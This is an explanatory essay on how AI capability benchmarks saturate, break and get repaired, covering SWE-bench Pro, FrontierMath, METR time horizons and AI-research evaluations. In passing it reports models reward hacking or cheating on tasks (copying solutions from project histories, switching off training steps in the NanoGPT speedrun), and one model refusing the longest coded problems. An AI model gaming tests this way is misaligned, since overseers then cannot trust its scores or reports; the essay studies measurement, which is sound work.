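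A model can still score above this ceiling if it has learned what the tests for faulty tasks require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning gave the approximate software release that introduced the parameter. When few sound tasks remain unsolved, this kind of knowledge can determine which model ranks first.

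OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

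If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 73%, even using the lower count of broken tasks. But some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. Without those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark would still be unfair to a sound solution, so a model that works honestly could score at most roughly 75%.

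The top score of 80.3% therefore suggests that models passed some unfair tasks by guessing, remembering or looking up the missing details. In Cursor's sealed environment, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, just below this rough ceiling. It may have been close to solving every task that could be solved from its description.

### How much of the rise is real

Most of the long-term rise is probably real. The best score on SWE-bench Pro began at 23.3%, and Opus 4.8 later scored 87.1% in the ordinary environment and 73.0% in the sealed one. If the earliest model used no shortcuts, 78% of the rise remains in the sealed environment. Just over half remains after subtracting another 16 points, the larger of the two drops on the altered DeepSWE tasks, to account for familiarity. This estimate is crude because it combines different benchmarks and testers, and it is probably too low because some of the 16 points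 may reflect harder tasks.

Broader measures also suggest real improvement. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that estimated ability rises with release date in all four subjects it covers. Ho and colleagues derived ability scores from 38 benchmarks, and these scores predict fairly well the length of software tasks the same models can complete. A leak in one benchmark could not produce that pattern, although training practices that affect many benchmarks could contribute to it. Both models tested on MaxxBench still solved more than 60% of the tasks after the changes.

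Small gains near the ceiling are much less reliable, because a little memorization or copying can change the ranking of the best models. This matters more to someone choosing between two new models than to someone comparing this year's models with those from three years ago.

Even a legitimate pass is weaker evidence of useful work than it seems. METR (2026), which tests AI agents, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. A score of 60% on the benchmark therefore does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of a real project's issues without help. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, since better elicitation or human feedback might fix many of the faults.

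## Repairing, renewing and retiring a benchmark

When a benchmark stops separating the best models, its maintainers can correct the items, hide them, replace them or make them harder. They can also turn to problems that nobody has solved, or stop running the test. Most of these choices make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

### Correcting the items or the grading

In May 2026 Epoch AI was using AI models to look for mistakes in FrontierMath, its collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. A notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

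If between a third and 42% of the problems had wrong answers in the key, a model that answered every problem correctly would have scored only 58% to 67%. A model that scored 30% on the old version, without matching any of the wrong answers, would have solved 45% to 52% of the sound problems. It would score about that much on the new version without having improved.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Old comparisons between models therefore mostly still hold, but a trend over time must use scores from a single version. Epoch AI has kept the first version available and rerun some older models on the second. Rerunning is possible only while the older models are still available, but if only the answer key changed, a maintainer could regrade saved answers instead.

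Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% to 98%, but the correction accounts for little of that rise. Errors affected 19 of Tier 4's 50 original problems. A score of 5% is two or three problems, or about 8% of the 31 sound ones, so the errors lowered the score by only about three points.

Maintainers can also keep the items and grade the answers more finely. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to compare models' existing answers in a knockout tournament. On each of four saturated benchmarks, it ranked eight models with similar scores. The rankings agreed closely with those from judging every pair (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00), and on HumanEval the tournament cost about a third as much. But both rankings come from AI judges, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. If every model has solved a mathematics problem correctly,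 the judge can compare only how they wrote their solutions, which is a different ability.

### Hiding the items

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In version 5, released in late October 2026, tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the score. Also in version 5, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell further behind the leader. The best of them had trailed by three points in the previous version. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports a 12-point gap in version 5, between Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models with released weights scored 32.

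IT之家 suggests that open-weight models lost points in version 5 that they had gained by preparing for public questions. But version 5 also gives much more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those.

The results on individual tests give only limited support to the first explanation. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private programming test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi 25.5%, about the same as Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%). Two of Kimi's widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 37% against 68% for Opus 5.5, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* marks neither test as private. With the weights it lists, these two tests account for up to 7.5 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5.

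Familiarity with public questions could still matter. Terminal-Bench-Science is at version 0.1, so developers may have had little time to prepare for it. Kimi also has the highest score on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it stated requirements from the hidden tests on nine tasks. A better experiment would give the same models public and private questions of the same type and difficulty, to test whether open-weight models' scores drop more on the private ones.

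Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. FrontierMath has published only 12 of its problems, so almost nobody outside Epoch AI could have found the errors in the rest. The unpublished problems are not hidden from every developer either, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. There is no good evidence yet that private tests take longer to saturate, although Akhtar and colleagues had only four to study.

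### Replacing items on a schedule

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that LiveBench uses recent questions to reduce contamination and objective answers to reduce reliance on AI judges. A batch of questions is as safe from contamination as a private test for any model whose training ended before the batch appeared. However, the maintainers must keep writing and checking new questions, and other testers must agree to adopt each version.

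New batches may also differ in difficulty from old ones. Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 old questions and 60% on 200 new ones. The new questions seem harder by 10 points, but the standard error is nearly 5 points, so the true difference could be from about 1 to 19 points. Larger batches would narrow this range, as would keeping some questions from one batch to the next.

Artificial Analysis replaces whole tests in its index, which can make progress look like decline. The Decoder reported that the index's top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4 in January 2026. By August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. The newer Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58, but the lower score doesn't mean it is a weaker model. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

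### Chaining easy steps together

A benchmark builder can make a hard problem by combining several easier ones so that the final answer depends on all of them. If a model solves each easier problem with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 51% |
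| 99% | 98% | 90% | 88% |

A chained test therefore measures reliability, which matters in long jobs where one mistake can spoil the result. It also saturates once models become reliable. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, a problem would need about 105 steps to bring the score back down to 35%.

*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) applies this idea to 30 private problems with two to thirteen steps each. A published example has seven steps, including finding a label in a table from a research paper, solving a graph theory problem, and finding the date a credit card ended its cashback offer. The model must combine the answers into one exact string. Some problems also come after thousands of characters of irrelevant text about an imaginary user and are written in a code that the model must translate first.

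GPT-5.5 did best, solving 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%). With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 61%. Swayne expects saturation in one to two years. If every problem had ten steps, GPT-5.5 would need to raise its success rate per step from about 92% to 99% to score 90%, which means cutting its failure rate per step to about an eighth. The length of task that models can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the failure rate halves with each doubling, this improvement would take about 12 to 21 months.

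Much of the difficulty may come from the harness. The grading program could read an answer in only 50 of the three models' 90 replies, and 30 of those answers were correct, so two-thirds of the failures lacked a readable answer. Some models stopped early or reached a limit on tool use, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused all four of the longest coded problems. Only one of Opus 4.7's readable answers was wrong. Swayne notes that it would have come first if it had been as accurate on the problems it did not answer as on those it did.

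Chaining also compounds errors in the answer key. If the key is right for 97% of steps, it is right for only 74% of ten-step problems. Swayne had people check the AI-generated steps, but a chained test needs more careful checking than an ordinary one. Its results should also include a score for each step, because a zero on the full chain could come from one impossible step or ten unreliable ones. The project cost only $163, including the model runs, so a larger set should be affordable.

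### Using problems nobody has solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It has one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

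These models could not have memorised the solutions, because none existed when they were trained. The benchmark needs no answer key, and a proof that passes the checker is almost certainly correct. A fixed list of problems also shows the failure rate, which developers leave out when they announce only their successes. At $300 per attempt, each of Astra's two solutions cost about $10,000, including failed attempts.

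Astra's 3% is hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows how many of the conjectures are within reach of any mathematician or machine. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, whose ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

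The score also depends on the budget. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the solution cost $405 and did not count. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised its total to five. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three tries. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

A lead of two problems to none is too small to be statistically significant. The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra is the strongest of the five models, at least on these problems. All ten of its attempts at the two conjectures that counted succeeded, so an equally able model would be unlikely to fail on both.

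A benchmark made of open problems also shrinks as they are solved. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. When testing models trained after a solution appears, Epoch AI can drop that problem and compare all models on the rest. If it dropped all 17, the remaining 51 would be harder on average, so a model better than Astra could score lower on them than Astra did on the full set.

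Other projects avoid Lean. Answers to Epoch AI's *Open Problems* must be objects that a custom program can check, but those programs take a lot of work to write, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so every problem has a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees graded 39 submissions by hand in First Proof's second round, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

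### The cost of a human baseline

Harder tasks also make human baselines more expensive. If two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, they need 3,200 hours in total, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. GDPval's figures imply that its experts cost about $54 an hour. At that rate, the baselines would cost about $170,000. At $200 an hour for scarce specialists, they would cost $640,000. If the maintainer could find twenty people to work full time, they could finish in four weeks.

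Even then, two people give only a rough idea of how long any one task takes. If people's times on the same task typically differ from the average by a factor of two, an estimate from two people will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. These errors mostly cancel over fifty tasks, so the benchmark's overall average is much more reliable.

The cost also rises as models improve. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, a test that is equally hard for them a year later needs tasks eight times as long, and the same baseline would take 25,600 hours. Swayne left out a human baseline partly because of the cost, and argues that a benchmark can compare models without one. It can, but the scores then don't show whether a model is better or worse than a person.

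### When to retire a benchmark

Swayne calls a benchmark saturated once any model scores above 90% with one attempt per problem. This simple rule ignores both the benchmark's ceiling and chance. The original FrontierMath had a ceiling of no more than about 67%, so a model could have solved every sound problem and the benchmark still wouldn't have counted as saturated. Relay-Bench would count as saturated if a model solved 28 of 30 problems, even though that model's true success rate could be as low as 79%.

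A better reason to stop ranking models with a benchmark is that the best models solve nearly every sound question and the question-by-question comparison described earlier cannot separate them. Widespread faults or leaks can also justify retiring a benchmark, even while scores still differ. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified for both of these reasons.

Artificial Analysis has repeatedly retired tests. Its January update removed AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and the programming test LiveCodeBench. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on AIME 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It now lists 14 "legacy" evaluations, but some, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the original Humanity's Last Exam, have newer or reduced versions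 in the current index.

Before retiring a test, a maintainer should run several models on both the old test and its replacement. Without those results, nobody can tell how much of a change in scores comes from the models and how much from the new test.

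## Measuring ability by task length and by combined scores

Most benchmarks can compare only models of similar ability. A test that challenged GPT-2 in 2019 is trivial for a current model, and GPT-2 would score zero on most current tests. Researchers have built two scales to cover the whole range. METR's *time horizon* measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

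### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored by a program. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up software that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

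METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

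METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets the results in the second column below.

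| Human time | Invented success rate | Curve with *H* = 2 hours, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 20% |

The curve crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at 30 minutes, so those are the model's 50% and 80% horizons. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so each doubling of task length has the same effect, which here is to halve the odds of success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, rather than a quarter as long as they are here, so their curves were slightly flatter.

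A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model itself is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

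### The record from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

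| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and the others from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months, about half the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had found. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would mean a doubling every 4.8 months at the lower end and every 2.1 months at the upper end. David Rein of METR called the measurement extremely noisy, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact. Even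 4.8 months is well below seven, so noise in this one estimate can't explain the whole speed-up since 2024.

METR extended the scale again on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations, than at programming. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

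Estimates of how long humans take are less certain for longer tasks, because few people can spend a week or more on each one. If experts estimate 40 hours for tasks that really take 20, a time horizon based on those tasks will be twice as long as it should be.

### When a model outgrows the tasks

The curve can establish a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. Suppose these five tasks each take 20 hours and alone determine a new model's horizon. With *b* = 1, a model that solves three of them has a horizon of 30 hours. Solving four would raise the horizon to 80 hours, and solving only two would lower it to 13.

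Shorter tasks narrow this range only slightly if the model solves nearly all of them. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

The statistical method also matters more when few tasks are left. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

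Cheating can change the result much more. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacking, and several people then review the flagged attempts. The result depends on how METR counts the confirmed cases. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on three and failing four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With *b* = 1, these rates give horizons of about 7, 12 and 24 hours.

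METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

Each way of counting the attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts, although it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting them as failures gives the best evidence of what the model can do honestly, but it underrates a model that could have solved the tasks without cheating. This is a serious drawback when deciding whether to release a model, because underestimating its abilities is then a worse mistake than overestimating them.

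### Objections to the tasks, the testers and the 50% mark

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unlike real work that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program must be able to score each task, no task involves working with others, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences. They also rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is a good defense of the trend, at least within the range of messiness that METR's tasks cover, but it does not show that the horizons themselves apply to ordinary work.

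OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These horizons are crude estimates, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data.

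In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work, where they predict a horizon of nearly nine hours, and 41 times too long for Google's.

Part of this gap comes from whose time the two measures use. METR's human testers are new to each project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make repairs to METR's own software than its maintainers did. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, an outsider would need 11 to 40 hours for a 2.2-hour task, which is consistent with METR's 50% horizons for the best models. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes would become 1.3 to 4.8 hours, still well short of nine hours. Naam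 is therefore probably right that benchmarks overstate how reliably models do real research, but the true gap is probably much smaller than 33-fold.

Witkin also complains that METR's human testers are a very small and biased sample. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. But only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST, the group that includes most of the longer tasks, succeeded. METR leaves out the failures when it calculates how long a task takes, which makes hard tasks seem shorter than they are.

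Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice its true value, every model's horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

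The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger testers on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for data to test this. Suppose the recorded times were right for one-hour tasks, but tasks recorded as 16 hours really took 32. A rise in the recorded horizon from one hour to 16 would then be five doublings instead of four, and an apparent doubling time of four months would really be 3.2 months.

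In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to measuring difficulty by human time and to using a 50% success rate. The first objection is partly justified, because human time predicts a model's success only on average. GPT-5's success rate on tasks of similar length ranged from 0% to 100%.

METR replies to the second objection that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend, and that a much higher bar would be hard to measure. In the invented example, the 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR would need many tasks that short, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. Still, the choice of success rate can change how much a particular model seems to improve on older ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.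 Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', so a user who needed reliable results might have noticed little improvement.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores, and it does not need data on how long tasks take people.

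Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of one, so a model that scores 88% on either benchmark is two units above a model that scores 50% on it. Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark. Model B scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 50% on the harder one. Model C scores 88% on the harder benchmark and was not tested on the easier one. B is therefore two units above A, and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A even though A and C have no benchmark in common.

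Without B, we could not compare A with C, because only B's scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. Errors in B's scores therefore distort the comparison. If a poor harness had reduced B's score on the harder benchmark to 38%, that benchmark would seem half a unit harder, and C's estimated ability would wrongly rise by half a unit. If many models had taken both benchmarks, most such errors would average out.

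The shared models' scores need to be far from both zero and the ceiling. A difference between 98% and 99% may come from a few faulty questions, but on the logistic curve it corresponds to the same difference in ability as one between 50% and 67%.

Epoch AI has to choose the zero point of its scale because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. It also chooses the size of the unit. On this scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which would make Astra's horizon roughly ten times as long as GPT-5's. Forecasters use this rule to estimate horizons that METR can't measure directly, but it comes from models METR has measured and may not hold for more capable ones.

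A single number also hides differences between abilities. If one model is better at mathematics and another at office work, which one ranks higher may depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Gregory Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability, including these two, has equal intervals, so an apparent acceleration may be an artefact of the scale. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation, because its numbers give only the order of hardness. It puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is far larger than that between topaz and corundum.

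To see how this affects time horizons, suppose a model has the same chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If that chance rises from 90% to 95%, the 50% horizon doubles, from 6.6 to 13.5 hours. A rise from 99% to 99.5% also doubles it, from 69 to 138 hours. If each doubling took four months, a chart of time horizons on a logarithmic scale would show steady progress, while a chart of hourly reliability would show progress slowing to a tenth of its former pace. Both charts rank the models in the same order, and the data alone can't show which one measures ability in equal steps.

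The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, because its intervals depend on the choice of a logistic curve. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and predict the same scores. Anthropic uses its own index, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lewis's argument implies that the underlying ability may not have sped up by the same factor.

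The objection does not undermine some claims about pace. If one developer reaches a given score four months after another, it is four months behind on any scale that ranks models in the same order. The objection is also weaker against claims that the pace changed suddenly. A smooth change of scale turns a straight line into a gentle curve, and it could produce a sharp bend only if it distorted the scale at the level the best models had reached at that moment.

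Researchers could test for such a distortion by looking at developers who were further behind. If the scale caused the bend, these developers' models should show the same bend later, when they reach the same score. If progress sped up across the industry, the bend should appear in their models at about the same date, at a lower score.

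## Testing whether AI can do AI research

AI systems that are good at AI research could speed up the development of their successors. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Researchers can't observe such a speedup before it happens, so they measure things that should accompany it, such as skill at machine-learning exercises and the pace at which a company's models improve. The exercises are the easiest to score, but they are the least direct measure of how much AI would speed up AI research.

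Speeding up one part of research helps only as much as that part matters. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time. An AI system that makes coding ten times faster makes the researcher 1.8 times faster, and one that writes code instantly only doubles the researcher's speed. The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, although in practice they would probably do more of whatever had become cheap.

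### Engineering exercises

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a set of data. The benchmark compares a model's entry with the competition's original leaderboard, which already provides a human baseline. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each, and in about twice as many with eight attempts. Contamination is a particular worry because many Kaggle competitors publish their solutions.

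PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether a model can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 requirements, and an AI model grades whether each one is met. The best model at release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1.

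METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed them so that most human experts could make some progress in eight hours. Each task is scored on how good the result is, not on whether it matches a single right answer. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas much faster than people but gained less from extra time.

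Those results come from models that are now about two years old. Anthropic has since said that all its automated tests of AI research are close to saturation. Low scores on such tests used to be good evidence that a model could not do much AI research, but high scores are weaker evidence that it can, because the tests provide the problem, the data and the measure of success, which researchers usually have to find themselves.

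### Improving a program that experts have already improved

On RE-Bench, people overtook the agents as the time limit grew. METR now looks for a similar crossover as the budget grows. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person does better on larger ones. The budget covers labour, the agent's running costs and the computation for experiments.

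The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's first measurement, which uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by Claude Opus 4.6 that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

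METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised version. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. A person could have achieved Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750, so its horizon could be no higher than that, even if it spent more. METR estimates that the six models' horizons range from zero to $3,300.

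The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be added to the project, but he found most of them unoriginal. He singled out one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 and said most of the rest were parameter adjustments. Some agents cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The figure for human cost is very uncertain. The contest's 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each, but METR puts the total human effort at $250,000. Both estimates can be right only if many of the gains cost much less than $2,500. If the early gains were cheap and the next 1% would have cost a person $5,000, Opus 4.8's improvement would be worth $7,500 and the horizons would be higher. They would still be small compared with the total human effort, but METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6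 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

### Choosing what to work on

The speedrun is scored by time, but much of research consists of deciding what is worth measuring. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added tasks that require this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, where no program can check the answer. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

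The significance of the first result depends on how often people produce a useful evaluation. If METR's staff found one human design in ten useful, a set of 20 equally good AI designs would contain no useful ones about 12% of the time. The staff may also be unusually demanding about proposals in their own specialty. But judging evaluations is part of their job, so they are well placed to say whether a design would help them.

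OpenAI's researchers still attribute most of the main ideas behind recent models to people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that they credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

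### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can also measure how well their agents do the work that researchers give them. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, with a similar rise on longer tasks (see the previous section). This method doesn't require invented tasks, but nobody controls which tasks researchers hand over.

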